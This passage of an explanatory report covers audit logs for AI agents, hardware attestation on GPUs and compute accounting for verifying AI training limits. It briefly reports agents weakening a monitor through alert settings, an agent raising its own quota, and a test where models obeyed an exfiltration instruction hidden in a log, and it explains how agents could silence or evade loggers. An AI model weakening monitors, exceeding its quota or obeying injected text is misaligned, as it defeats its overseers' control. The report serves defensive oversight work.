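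PunkGo, Zhang's recorder for agents on personal computers, runs on the same machine as the agent. It is an ordinary program on top of the operating system, though Zhang calls it a kernel. Zhang assumes that PunkGo's code and the hardware are sound and that the agent lacks administrator rights. If the agent has those rights, the operator would need to move PunkGo to another machine or confine the agent to a virtual machine.

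PunkGo also relies on the agent to report what happened. The agent runs a command, then submits the exit code and hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks the format of the submission but not whether the hashes match real data. It doesn't log actions that it rejects because the agent lacks permission or has used up its budget. Zhang suggests that an operator could choose to log forbidden attempts. This would be worth doing for compute, because it is useful to know that an agent has repeatedly requested chips it isn't allowed to use, even if it never gets them. PunkGo takes about 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action and handles roughly 400 actions per second, which is fast enough for one person's agents and probably for most job logs, but much too slow for system calls.

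### Rules for adding and deleting entries

A machine that sends entries to a log should have a credential that lets it add entries but not change or delete them. WinSeal relies on a remote server that enforces this rule. HardLog's device enforces the same rule with a counter that marks where the next entry goes, and only a remote administrator with the right key can reset it.

An append-only credential still lets an agent add false entries or fill the storage with useless ones. When HardLog's device is almost full, it refuses new entries, and the machine blocks any program whose next action would have to be logged. This protects the existing log but stops work. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that a typical machine produces at most about a gigabyte of logs a day, so 64 gigabytes should last around two months. A cluster could use a milder rule, refusing new jobs but letting current ones finish.

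Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting entries, often until a fixed date. Physical write-once drives are slow, and someone has to replace them when they fill up. One such USB drive took 128 milliseconds to save a megabyte, compared with 5.9 milliseconds for HardLog's device. Some cloud storage applies a similar rule in software, and Kodathala suggests using it to hold the latest hash of aiAuthZ's log. The full entries need the same protection so that investigators can read them later. No administrator should be able to shorten the retention period once it is set, because an agent might obtain that administrator's credentials.

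The log should keep entries for longer than it takes to notice a problem. In the ExploitGym incident, about three weeks passed between the first signs and the discovery of the Hugging Face credentials, so a log that kept entries for only two weeks would have lost those signs by then.

Long retention can conflict with a duty to erase personal data. aiAuthZ clears the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes and decisions, so the hash chain can still be verified. Truly write-once storage does not allow this. Zhang proposes encrypting entries with separate keys and destroying a key when the data it protects must be erased, though PunkGo does not yet do this.

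The people who administer the agent's machines should not also administer the log. aiAuthZ separates users, the agent's runtime and the administrators who set policy and export records. This separation offers little protection if the agent runs under the account of an engineer who can administer both the machines and the log. An operator should therefore check which credentials the agent can reach, as well as which ones it is supposed to use.

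### Silence as an alarm

Sequence numbers don't show that the latest entries are missing, so a machine whose logger has stopped may look idle. Requiring regular reports solves this, because a missing report is a warning sign. In Custos, an auditor sends each machine a challenge containing a new number, so the machine cannot reuse an old answer. The machine must return its latest entries, signed by its secure hardware, before a deadline. If it doesn't, the auditor alerts an administrator. With a challenge every minute and a ten-second deadline, an agent that stopped the logger just after one audit would trigger an alarm within about 70 seconds.

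Machines can also audit one another and keep copies of one another's logs. Suppose a compromised machine has 100 peers, of which 50 are also compromised, and Custos stores each block of entries on four peers chosen at random. The chance that all four are compromised is

(50/100) × (49/99) × (48/98) × (47/97) ≈ 5.9%

With ten copies it falls to about 0.06%. Paccagnella and colleagues measured a 3% network overhead for their auditing scheme. Randomly placed copies don't help if one agent has administrator rights across the whole cluster, so at least one copy should be on a system with different administrators.

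Crashes and network faults also cause silence. Ahmad and colleagues point out that tamper-evident loggers raise false alarms after harmless crashes, and administrators who receive too many may start to ignore them. A reasonable first response is to stop sending new jobs to the silent machine while someone investigates. A machine under an agent's control can also answer on time with an incomplete log, so there should be an alarm when, for example, the scheduler has assigned 64 chips to a machine group whose logs show no activity.

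### Approval for changes to logging

An agent may not need to tamper with the log if it can change what the log collects. The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitor did so through alert settings and ordinary code changes. Turning off a recorder, shortening a retention period or muting an alert should therefore require approval from someone outside the team that runs the agent. Approval from an agent that the first one launched would not be independent.

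PunkGo's approval mechanism could serve this purpose. The operator lists the kinds of action that need approval. When an agent submits one, PunkGo logs the request and holds the action until a person decides, while the agent continues with other work. If the operator has set a time limit and nobody answers within it, PunkGo refuses the action. After an approval, PunkGo checks the agent's permissions again in case they changed during the wait. Logging the request first is especially useful for changes to logging, because the record of who asked is safe before the change takes effect. But the mechanism covers only actions that the agent submits. aiAuthZ complements it by keeping the rules on the gateway, where the agent cannot edit them.

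### Log text as untrusted input

Even a log that an agent can't alter may contain text the agent wrote, such as job names, declared purposes and error messages. It may also contain text from web pages or documents the agent read. If another model reviews the log, it could mistake an instruction in this text for one from its operator.

Kodathala tested a similar situation by hiding an instruction to send out data in the middle of a harmless log. Five models read versions of about 500 to 48,000 tokens, the pieces of text that models process. They tried to carry out the instruction in 12 of 20 cases, and the gateway blocked all 12 attempts. GPT-5 mini refused at every length, two models obeyed at every length, and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused in the shortest log but obeyed in the three longer ones. The test used a single instruction, and newer models may resist it better. But the risk is practical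 because investigators already delegate much of their reading to models, as METR did with the ExploitGym transcripts.

A reviewing model should have no tools that can change the log, grant permissions or send data elsewhere. An ordinary program can extract the chip counts and times and compare them with the scheduler's record, so those checks do not depend on how a model interprets the text. Human reviewers also need to check any approval mentioned in a job's description against the permission that was actually granted.

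## Can the hardware vouch for its own records?

The scheduler, the gateway and the log server usually run on machines that the operator controls, so their records carry little weight with a regulator who suspects the operator. The chips are a possible exception, because the operator owns them but did not make them. If the manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip that the owner cannot read, the chip can sign statements that the owner cannot forge. An attestation is a signed statement of this kind about which software or firmware a machine is running. (Firmware is the low-level code that controls a device's own components.)

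### Attestation step by step

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a server is running an approved logging program. Designs differ in detail, but the usual procedure has four steps:

1. During manufacture, the chip gets a unique secret key, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, prefer chips that generate the key themselves, because then no copy ever exists elsewhere.
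2. When the server starts, each layer of software measures the next layer before running it. The measurement is a hash of that layer's code, and the chip adds it to a protected register.
3. The regulator sends a challenge, which is a random number that nobody has used before.
4. The chip signs the register's value together with the random number. The regulator checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the register with the value that approved software would produce.

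The chip updates the register with the same kind of formula that links a hash chain:

new register = H(old register || measurement)

Software can therefore add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value. Suppose a server starts its firmware, then its operating system, then the logging program. If the operator has replaced the logging program with one that ignores certain jobs, the third measurement will differ, and so will the final value. The replacement cannot hide the change, because the operating system measured it before it ran. As in Custos, the random number stops the operator from reusing an old reply.

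Many chips also have secure boot, which blocks firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature. But an old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the usual remedy, rollback protection, in which the chip stores a minimum version number and rejects anything older.

### Isolating the logger and protecting its past

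A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected space where code runs isolated from the rest of the machine. In data centres it is often a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the hardware encrypts with keys that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never hold. If the logging program and its signing key are inside the TEE, an agent with administrator rights on the host cannot read the key or alter the program.

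TEEs could also make Schneier and Kelsey's forward-secure logs more useful against an operator who might keep the old keys. A regulator can read the logging program's code in advance to confirm that it erases old keys, then use attestation to check that the same code was started in the TEE.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can't protect the logger from an agent with administrator rights in the same virtual machine, so the agent and the logger need separate virtual machines. It also can't correct false figures from the scheduler. Whoever controls the host can switch the TEE off, so operators still need an alarm for missing reports.

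The logger normally keeps old entries on an ordinary disk, so they need separate protection. An operator could restore last week's copy of that disk, and all the hashes and signatures in the log would still be valid. A monotonic counter makes this detectable because its value can rise but never fall, even when the power is off. The logger raises the counter by one for each entry and signs the new value along with the latest hash. If the restored log ends at entry 4,100 and the counter stands at 4,250, the regulator knows that 150 entries are missing. The regulator must get the counter's value from the chip with a fresh challenge, since the operator could otherwise present an old reading as the current one.

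These counters are awkward for fast-changing quantities. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow to write and wears out, so a chip cannot save a new total after every arithmetic operation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the total about once an hour and keeping enough electricity in reserve to save the latest value if the power fails. Another option is to round the total up at every restart, so that cutting the power can never lower it. Slow writes and wear are not serious problems for a log of jobs, which grows slowly.

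### What a valid attestation leaves open

A valid attestation establishes which code or firmware started on a particular chip, but not that the code is free of flaws. An intruder who exploits a flaw after start-up leaves the register unchanged, so the machine can keep producing valid attestations until somebody restarts it. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security hardware, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

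Attestation also does not show what other chips were doing. An operator with 1,000 chips might send valid attestations for 900 of them. The remaining 100 could be broken, in storage or training a model, and the 900 attestations would be the same in each case. A chip that attests on Monday may also run different software on Tuesday. Petrie and Aarne make this point about TEE-based training records, which are harder to falsify than ordinary ones but do not prevent a developer from running other work without them.

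Baker and colleagues think secure boot could ensure that a chip's signed record of its work is complete, if secure boot were permanent and the approved firmware recorded every job. Their protocol for this is still an outline.

A counter of all the work a chip has ever done could help too. Suppose the counter rose by the equivalent of 700 hours of full-rate work in November, but the log accounts for only 600. The operator would have to explain the other 100 hours, even if the chip was running unapproved software at the time. This works only if the regulator also has a complete list of the operator's chips.

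### What current data-centre chips can attest

The best independent account of a current design is *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), which examines confidential computing on the H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that NVIDIA sells for AI work. Much of the system is closed, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues pieced together how it works by intercepting exchanges between NVIDIA's software and the chip. The GPU can use confidential computing only with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor.

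NVIDIA fuses a unique identity key into each H100 during manufacture. At start-up, the chip combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign attestation reports. Each report contains 64 records, with hashes of components such as firmware and configuration settings.

A program in the virtual machine then checks the report. It follows a chain of five certificates from the GPU to NVIDIA's root certificate, using its own copy of the root in case someone has compromised the GPU's driver. It checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked, downloads signed lists of the expected measurements from another, and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. If everything matches, the user can release the GPU for work. None of these checks covers how many jobs the GPU has run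 or for how long.

Gu and colleagues also tested how well confidential mode isolates the GPU from its host. They read about 4.2 million locations in the GPU's control registers, and 1,042 still returned non-zero values. NVIDIA has not documented what most of the registers do, and the researchers want it to explain why those 1,042 locations remain readable. They also found weaknesses in the exchange of commands between driver and GPU that might let a hostile host interfere with how the commands run. Such interference would matter for any future usage record based on those commands. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

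The H100 is less suited to recording large training runs, which use many GPUs at once. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 does not protect traffic on NVLink, the fast direct connection between GPUs. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a remote party can check a signed measurement of the virtual machine together with the GPU's report, and the GPU releases its session keys only after these checks succeed.

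Customers still cannot verify everything about how their GPUs are connected. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examines a Blackwell B300 system, in which the host can divide the GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight for different customers. A customer can verify that its GPUs are in confidential mode and ready, and that the connections visible to it are healthy. But the attestation does not cover the host software that manages those connections, its configuration or the routing tables it sets up. A regulator who needs to know how many GPUs worked together on a training run would therefore have to rely partly on the host.

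The largest gap is in usage records. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that even high-end GPUs such as the H100 have no sealed log of their own activity, and that a privileged host can reset or forge their counters. Manufacturers included those counters to help programmers find faults and improve performance, so they had little reason to protect them from the owner. Today's hardware can help protect a program that keeps a usage log, but it doesn't supply trustworthy usage figures for it to record.

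### Chips that would record or limit their own use

O'Gara and colleagues propose secure meters to supply those figures. The meters would count quantities such as clock cycles, arithmetic operations and data transfers, and the owner could not reset the meters. A trusted execution environment (TEE) would collect the readings and the chip would sign them, so a regulator could check a developer's declared compute against a total the developer had not written.

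The same meters could limit how much work a chip does. Under offline licensing, a regulator or manufacturer signs a licence, with a serial number, that allows one named chip to do a fixed amount of work. The chip rejects licences meant for other chips and any serial number it has already passed. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives another licence. The chip needs no internet connection, so this method suits data centres that operators keep offline for security.

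*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design, called flexHEG. Each AI chip would share a secure enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small auditable chip that monitors the data and instructions going in and out of the AI chip. The guarantee processor could sign a statement that a training run stayed below some compute threshold without disclosing the exact total or anything else about the model. A developer that must show compliance with a rule like the EU's would reveal far less this way than by handing over a full log.

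Chips pass results back and forth, so adding up their running totals can count the same operations twice. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a chip that performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept a single running total, the first would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, when the true figure is 3,000. In their design, each guarantee processor keeps a separate count for every chip that contributed and attaches the list to any data it sends. The recipient adds any new chips to its own list and, for chips already there, keeps the higher count. A list covering a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

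A developer could still evade the count by importing the results of an earlier run as if they were ordinary data. The design would require an auditor to vouch for large imports, or impose a delay before anyone could use them. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 FLOP through successive runs would take more than two years. Petrie and Aarne present the design as a sketch, and it assumes that each chip's meter is accurate.

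The table separates the parts that already exist from those that still need work.

| Part | What exists | What a trustworthy usage record would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Key in the chip and signed start-up report | Built into H100 and Blackwell GPUs | Evidence about chips that send no report |
| TEE | Available on Intel and AMD processors and, together with them, on NVIDIA GPUs | Stronger protection against owners with physical access |
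| Usage meters | Performance counters that a privileged user can reset | Meters the owner cannot reset, through new hardware or possibly new firmware |
| Monotonic counters | In use in ordinary computing | A secure link to the GPU's meters |
| Guarantee processor | A prototype that measures power | A new chip, or a modified network card, on the GPU's data path |
| Secure enclosure | On sale for small cryptographic processors | A version that copes with the heat of an AI chip, up to 1,200 watts |

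Software that uses existing TEEs is the quickest option. Petrie and Aarne report that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are already working on signed records of the code and data used in training. Firmware updates could come next but would need the manufacturer's signature. Fitting a guarantee processor to existing servers, perhaps in the network card, might take two to four years if integration is easy.

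Building this capability into new chips would take longest, because developers would also have to stop using the old ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Even if manufacturers had started when the estimate appeared in April 2025, the change would not be complete until between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Regulators who need usage records before then will have to rely mainly on other evidence.

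### Owners with physical access

Researchers showed in 2025 that people with physical access to a server could break the protections of several commercial TEEs at low cost. According to Monfared and colleagues, NVIDIA considers advanced physical attacks outside the scope of its confidential computing.

That is a reasonable position for the product's original purpose, which is to protect a customer's data from a cloud provider with a reputation to lose. It is also good enough for most checks on an AI agent, which can't physically tamper with a chip itself, though it might persuade a person to help. But when a regulator is checking an operator, the operator owns the building and can work on the chips undisturbed. If it extracted a chip's private key, it could sign false statements in that chip's name. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart,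 2024) identifies this as the main security problem for chips that report their own location, and it applies equally to usage records.

The usual reply is that tampering need only be detectable. Petrie and Aarne suggest seals, cameras and inspections, which could work well against an operator that fears getting caught. Suppose an operator has tampered with 5% of its chips and inspectors examine 60 at random. The chance that they miss every altered chip is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, provided they can recognise tampering. Sampling is less likely to catch an operator that needs to alter only a few chips, which might be enough to defeat a limit on cluster size. Enforcing future limits against an operator that doesn't mind getting caught is much harder, and would require an enclosure that permanently disables the chip if opened.

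### Dependence on the manufacturer

Anyone who verifies an H100 relies on NVIDIA for the root certificate, the list of revoked certificates, the expected measurements and most of the firmware. A company that controls all of these could in principle make a chip pass verification when it should fail. A US regulator might accept that risk, but China would have little reason to accept it in a treaty with the United States.

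Baker and colleagues point out that manufacturers also have commercial reasons to put speed ahead of security. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself after a chip has left the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Petrie and Aarne would reduce this dependence by publishing the guarantee processor's design, so that outsiders could compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Three processors from different manufacturers could also run the same check, with the majority result accepted. Updates would need signatures from several parties, such as three out of five governments. These measures seem feasible for a small, simple chip but would be much harder to apply to a whole GPU, whose design is a trade secret. Baker and colleagues therefore also consider separate monitoring devices attached to AI chips, which both sides could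 inspect and which would not require replacing the chips. But such devices have to infer what a chip is doing from outside, which is less precise.

### The risk of abuse

Governments have tried to put oversight into hardware before. In the 1990s, the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which was built to let officials with legal authority listen to encrypted calls. It was never widely adopted, because of privacy objections and technical weaknesses. O'Gara and colleagues treat it as a warning. A body that could read usage records from every AI chip would learn a great deal about companies' work. If it could also withhold licences, it could shut down legitimate projects, and so could intruders who took over its systems.

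Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling compute would have significant potential for abuse. They reply that every rule could require approval from several major states, and that a system used only for verification would give states no coercive power they lack today. The second reply is too reassuring, because a state that receives reliable usage records can punish companies for what the records contain, even if it can't switch off their chips. Limiting what the records disclose would help more. O'Gara and colleagues would restrict monitoring to large systems of high-performance AI chips, and would let owners know about and consent to any disclosure.

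Recording can also be separated from enforcement, and an audit log needs only recording. Baker and colleagues describe a version of offline licensing in which a few of the operator's own chips issue all the licences, while the verifier monitors every message to and from those chips. The verifier would learn of each licence but could not refuse it.

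## Does the declared use add up to the available compute?

Meters that a chip's owner cannot reset are still years away. In the meantime, a verifier can treat a set of chips much as an accountant treats a warehouse: work out how much the chips could have done, subtract what the operator can show they did, and ask about the rest. This is compute accounting, and it uses one equation:

unexplained compute = capacity of the known chips − substantiated use − substantiated idle time

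Capacity is the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period. Use is substantiated if the verifier has evidence other than the operator's claim, such as a successful rerun of part of a job. Idle time also needs evidence, but a log cannot provide it, because neither an idle chip nor one doing unlogged work leaves an entry.

The equation can support a claim that something did not happen. Petrie and colleagues describe how a developer could prove it has not trained a model above some FLOP threshold. The developer would show that none of its verified workloads contributed to such a run, and that together they used the full capacity of its data centres. Scher and Thiergart set a more practical standard, which allows some compute to remain unexplained as long as it is too little for a violation.

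### One agent's job

The balance is simplest when an operator checks an agent. Suppose the operator rents the machines for job 70562 from a cloud provider. Three records should then all give 768 chip-hours. The last column shows a case where they differ.

| Record | Who keeps it | Chip-hours if the records agree | Chip-hours if the bill is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota ledger | The operator's budget system | 768 (balance falls from 1,000 to 232) | 768 |
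| Scheduler log | The operator's cluster software | 768 (64 chips for 12 hours) | 768 |
| Bill | The cloud provider | 768 | 896 |
| Unexplained | | 0 | 128 |

The billed hours are the capacity here because they are what the agent could have used. The extra 128 chip-hours might have come from all 64 chips working for two hours after the job ended, or from 16 other chips that the agent ran for eight hours without going through the scheduler. They may also be harmless. A provider may charge for the whole time a machine is reserved, so the operator should compare the billed start and end times with the job's before suspecting the agent.

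The match between the quota ledger and the scheduler is limited evidence, because a ledger often just deducts whatever the scheduler reports. An agent might also raise a quota, as one did in Apollo's 100-credit test. The bill is a better check because another company issues it. The operator still has to repeat the comparison for every account the agent can access, since a job charged to another project would not appear in any of these figures.

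### A facility over a month

Suppose a regulator is checking an operator with 10,000 chips. Over 30 days, the chips can provide 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours.

| Item | Chip-hours | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 7,200,000 | 100% |
| Substantiated use | 6,300,000 | 87.5% |
| Substantiated idle time | 756,000 | 10.5% |
| Unexplained | 144,000 | 2% |

A 2% remainder is equivalent to 200 chips running all month, or to all 10,000 chips running for 14.4 hours. The regulator cannot distinguish these cases using only the total, and would need to break the balance down by machine and by day.

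Whether an unexplained 2% is acceptable depends on the compute limit being enforced. With the assumptions used for the sample job (a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation), 144,000 chip-hours a month come to about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, a hidden run would take four years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Some proposed limits are much lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22, according to a comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A run using the unexplained 2% would pass the monitoring limit in a day and a half and the ban limit in about five months.

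Baker and colleagues aim to detect only large-scale use, which they define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months, so 200 chips would fall outside their target. They accept that observing chips from outside best suits agreements that can tolerate a small fraction of compute going undeclared. That fraction becomes more dangerous over time, as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute.

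### Why chip-hours are easier to balance than FLOP

As with the sample job, a verifier can count chip-hours directly but needs an estimate of utilisation to convert them to FLOP. Baker and colleagues point out that the chip-hour is already the industry's standard billing unit, and that several physical signs show when a chip is active. Utilisation, however, ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software.

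Utilisation still matters in a balance of chip-hours. By checking a declared training run, a verifier can establish how many operations the finished model required, but not how many hours the chips spent on them. The verifier has to work that out:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Suppose the facility's 6.3 million chip-hours of declared use were a single training run of 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which the operator says ran at 40% utilisation. If the true utilisation was higher, the run finished sooner than declared, and the chips were free for other work in the remaining time.

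| True utilisation | Chip-hours the run needed | Chip-hours left over | Equivalent in chips running all month | FLOP possible in the hours left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6,300,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 42% | 6,000,000 | 300,000 | 417 | 4.5 × 10^23 |
| 45% | 5,600,000 | 700,000 | 972 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 50% | 5,040,000 | 1,260,000 | 1,750 | 2.3 × 10^24 |

An error of five percentage points would therefore hide a run large enough to break the draft treaty's ban. The hidden compute would be almost five times the 2% remainder, but the facility's balance would still show only 2% unexplained.

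Baker and colleagues would deal with this by assuming that the operator works efficiently and counting only the hours an efficient run would need as explained. This protects the verifier but can penalise an honest operator. If the verifier assumed 45% utilisation and the operator achieved 40%, 700,000 hours of genuine work would appear unexplained. To reduce false alarms, the verifier could base the assumption on similar work on similar clusters, or help the operator run its chips more efficiently. Training runs commonly reach about 50%, so the potential gain is limited. Baker and colleagues still expect significant error, and list better estimates of achievable utilisation among the open research problems.

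### Recomputation

Even an exact count of the operations that chips performed would not show whether an operator had hidden some of its compute use. During training, a chip calculates many intermediate results that it needs again later. Keeping them all takes up scarce memory, so developers often discard some and recompute them. Scher and Thiergart describe a run declared at 10^25 FLOP for which the chips actually performed 1.5 × 10^25. The declaration could be honest, because it counts each necessary operation once. But if an operator claimed this much recomputation and did none, it could use 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's threshold, for undeclared work.

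As one remedy, Baker and colleagues consider estimating the operations performed from measurements such as power draw, and agreeing in advance how many are allowed for each declared operation. A one-to-one ratio, the strictest, would leave no room for hidden work but would make training substantially less efficient. It would be less of a problem for serving a finished model, because serving does not normally involve recomputation.

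Measurements may also fit more than one explanation. Baker and colleagues imagine two servers. Readings from the first fit either 100 operations of task A or 200 of task B, and readings from the second fit either 200 of A or 100 of B. An operator could declare 100 operations of each task when the servers did 200 of each, hiding half the work. The verifier can guard against this by accepting only combinations that use both servers efficiently.

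Scher and Thiergart describe a way to avoid these estimates for some chips. An operator could divide its chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections would carry the text of questions and answers, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a big model together. The verifier could then conclude that none of a pod's hours went to a large training run, whatever the pod's utilisation. Scher and Thiergart rate these limits as highly feasible and think they could be ready in less than a year. But the limits could hamper permitted work with images or video, and better methods for training over slow connections would weaken them.

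A verifier can also check declared use against network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that hashes and timestamps everything that enters or leaves a cluster. On request, the operator must show that its declared jobs account for that traffic. The design is still schematic and covers only clusters the verifier already knows about.

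### Evidence for each term

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks: that declared work is described accurately, that it follows the rules, that known clusters did no other work, and that nobody has a hidden cluster. The accounting equation covers the third check, but a false job description or a missing cluster would distort its result. The scheme is about as reliable as its weakest check, because an operator that wants to cheat will target that one.

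Scher and Thiergart would first locate AI chips and exclude those that could not support a large training run. For the rest, they would combine several kinds of evidence until too few chip-hours remained unaccounted for to allow a violation. They estimate how feasible each part is and how long it would take to develop.

| What the verifier needs to know | Proposed evidence | Feasibility | Time needed |
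|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips there are | A registry of owners and locations, with inspectors counting chips and checking their identifiers | High | Under 1 year |
| Where chips are, without a visit | The time each chip takes to answer servers in known places | High | 2–4 years |
| Whether there are undeclared sites | Satellite images | High | Under 1 year |
| Whether declared work took place | Rerunning parts of it | Medium | 1–5 years |
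| Whether chips were off | Disconnection from main and backup power | High | Under 1 year |
| Whether the total adds up | Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year |

These estimates date from November 2024 and assume strong political will. The last estimate looks optimistic, because compute accounting needs evidence of declared work, and rerunning could take up to five years. A government in a hurry could have inspectors read the operator's code instead, which needs little new technology but exposes some of the operator's most sensitive secrets. Baker and colleagues think operators could probably get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until there is substantial further research. They expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be available sooner, though it is unclear how well these would work against a determined state.

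### Counting the chips

An incomplete inventory is particularly damaging because declared use can still match the calculated capacity. If an operator leaves 500 chips off its list, that capacity falls by 360,000 chip-hours a month, and the operator can leave the same amount of use undeclared without creating a discrepancy.

Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than data centres. There are tens of thousands of data centres, and only a small fraction are likely to hold AI chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so new ones are fairly easy to register as they leave the factory. Baker and colleagues would follow random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, perhaps exempting owners of only a few. The draft treaty also suggests that governments buy broken chips and certify their destruction, so that nobody can repair them for use at an unmonitored site.

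Chips already in use are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But the large facilities in its public catalogue hold only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could also trace many of the other 4.5 million chips, leaving perhaps a million. Those would fill 100 facilities like the one in the example, so the 2% remainder at a single site is small by comparison.

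On-site inspections can test a declared inventory. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the operator's records. They note that the US export authorities know the total number of chips exported to a customer, but not how many are in a given building now. Inspectors also need to confirm that the equipment works. According to a 2026 US indictment, men linked to the server maker Super Micro used non-working replicas to conceal that the real servers had gone to China.

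Inspectors can discover that a listed chip is missing by sampling from the operator's list. To find chips that the operator never listed, they also need to pick chips from the racks and check whether they are on the list. Baker and colleagues would also have inspectors visit during construction to check that a data centre has no hidden rooms.

### Undeclared sites

Inspectors can count chips only in buildings they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Sites of that size need cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building. The cooling for 1,000 H100s looks much like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive equipment outside.

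The 10-megawatt figure comes from one open-source study. Its image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it, so the true limit is uncertain. Intelligence agencies may well detect smaller ones, but the draft treaty would monitor clusters with as few as 16 H100s, roughly 600 times smaller than those that satellites reliably find.

Under the same assumptions as before, a site with 10,000 chips could perform just over 10^25 FLOP in a month, enough to reach the EU's threshold.

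Deliberate concealment makes detection harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though hiding the larger number would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a site with 100,000 H100s could technically operate underwater, but only if demanding conditions were met. According to the paper, underground sites are easier to maintain, and no single method is enough to detect underwater ones. Baker and colleagues place more hope in human witnesses. For example, few companies have built underwater data centres, so an operator that hired one would create potential witnesses.

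### Showing that chips were idle

The operator of the example facility claims 756,000 idle chip-hours, equivalent to 1,050 chips switched off all month. If the operator didn't have to provide evidence for this claim, it could hide over five times as much compute use as the unexplained remainder.

If chips will stay unused for weeks, the simplest way to prove they are idle is to cut off their power. The verifier has to check backup generators as well as the main supply. Cutting the power would be wasteful during the short gaps between jobs, when an operator wants its chips ready to start again. The guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose could eventually confirm that chips are idle during those gaps.

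Electricity measurements could fill the gap sooner. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a monitor that had learned the current GPUs drew when idle and during ordinary serving flagged at least 99.9% of the short intervals that contained forbidden training. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for training in a whole facility's power use, which gives a verifier a check that does not depend on the operator's logs.

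### Work split across providers and sites

A balance can be correct at every site and still miss a violation. Suppose a rule limits each customer to 10^24 FLOP, and one customer buys 3 × 10^23 FLOP from each of four cloud providers. Each provider would truthfully report that the customer was within the limit, but the customer's total would be 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that providers share information, as US financial institutions do to detect fraud. The providers would need a reliable way to recognise the same customer even if it used a different subsidiary for each purchase. Checks on who ultimately owns each company would help, although complex ownership structures can defeat them. Under the proposal, providers would submit usage reports only twice a year, so a run lasting three or four months could be over before anyone added up the figures. The audits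 would also be limited to customers above a certain size, and a customer that split its purchases might fall below that size at every provider.

An operator can also divide work among its own facilities. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, so verifiers may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. If 50 facilities like the one in the example each left 2% of their available compute unexplained, the total would be 7.2 million chip-hours, as much as one facility could deliver in a month. A regulator should therefore limit the total unexplained compute across all of an operator's sites.

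Baker and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which an operator combines a little unexplained work at known sites with a little at hidden ones. They suggest setting the limit for each group of sites at half the amount that would break the rule. Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, that would allow 5 × 10^23 FLOP of unexplained work at known sites. The example facility's 2% remainder would reach that limit in less than two and a half months. The regulator should also keep a single register of declared jobs for all sites, so that an operator can't use the same training run to explain busy chips in two places.

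## Can declared work be checked by running it again?

Compute accounting needs evidence that declared work took place, and the most direct evidence comes from rerunning some of it. Rerunning all of it would take as much compute as the operator used, so practical schemes rerun a small random sample and compare the results.

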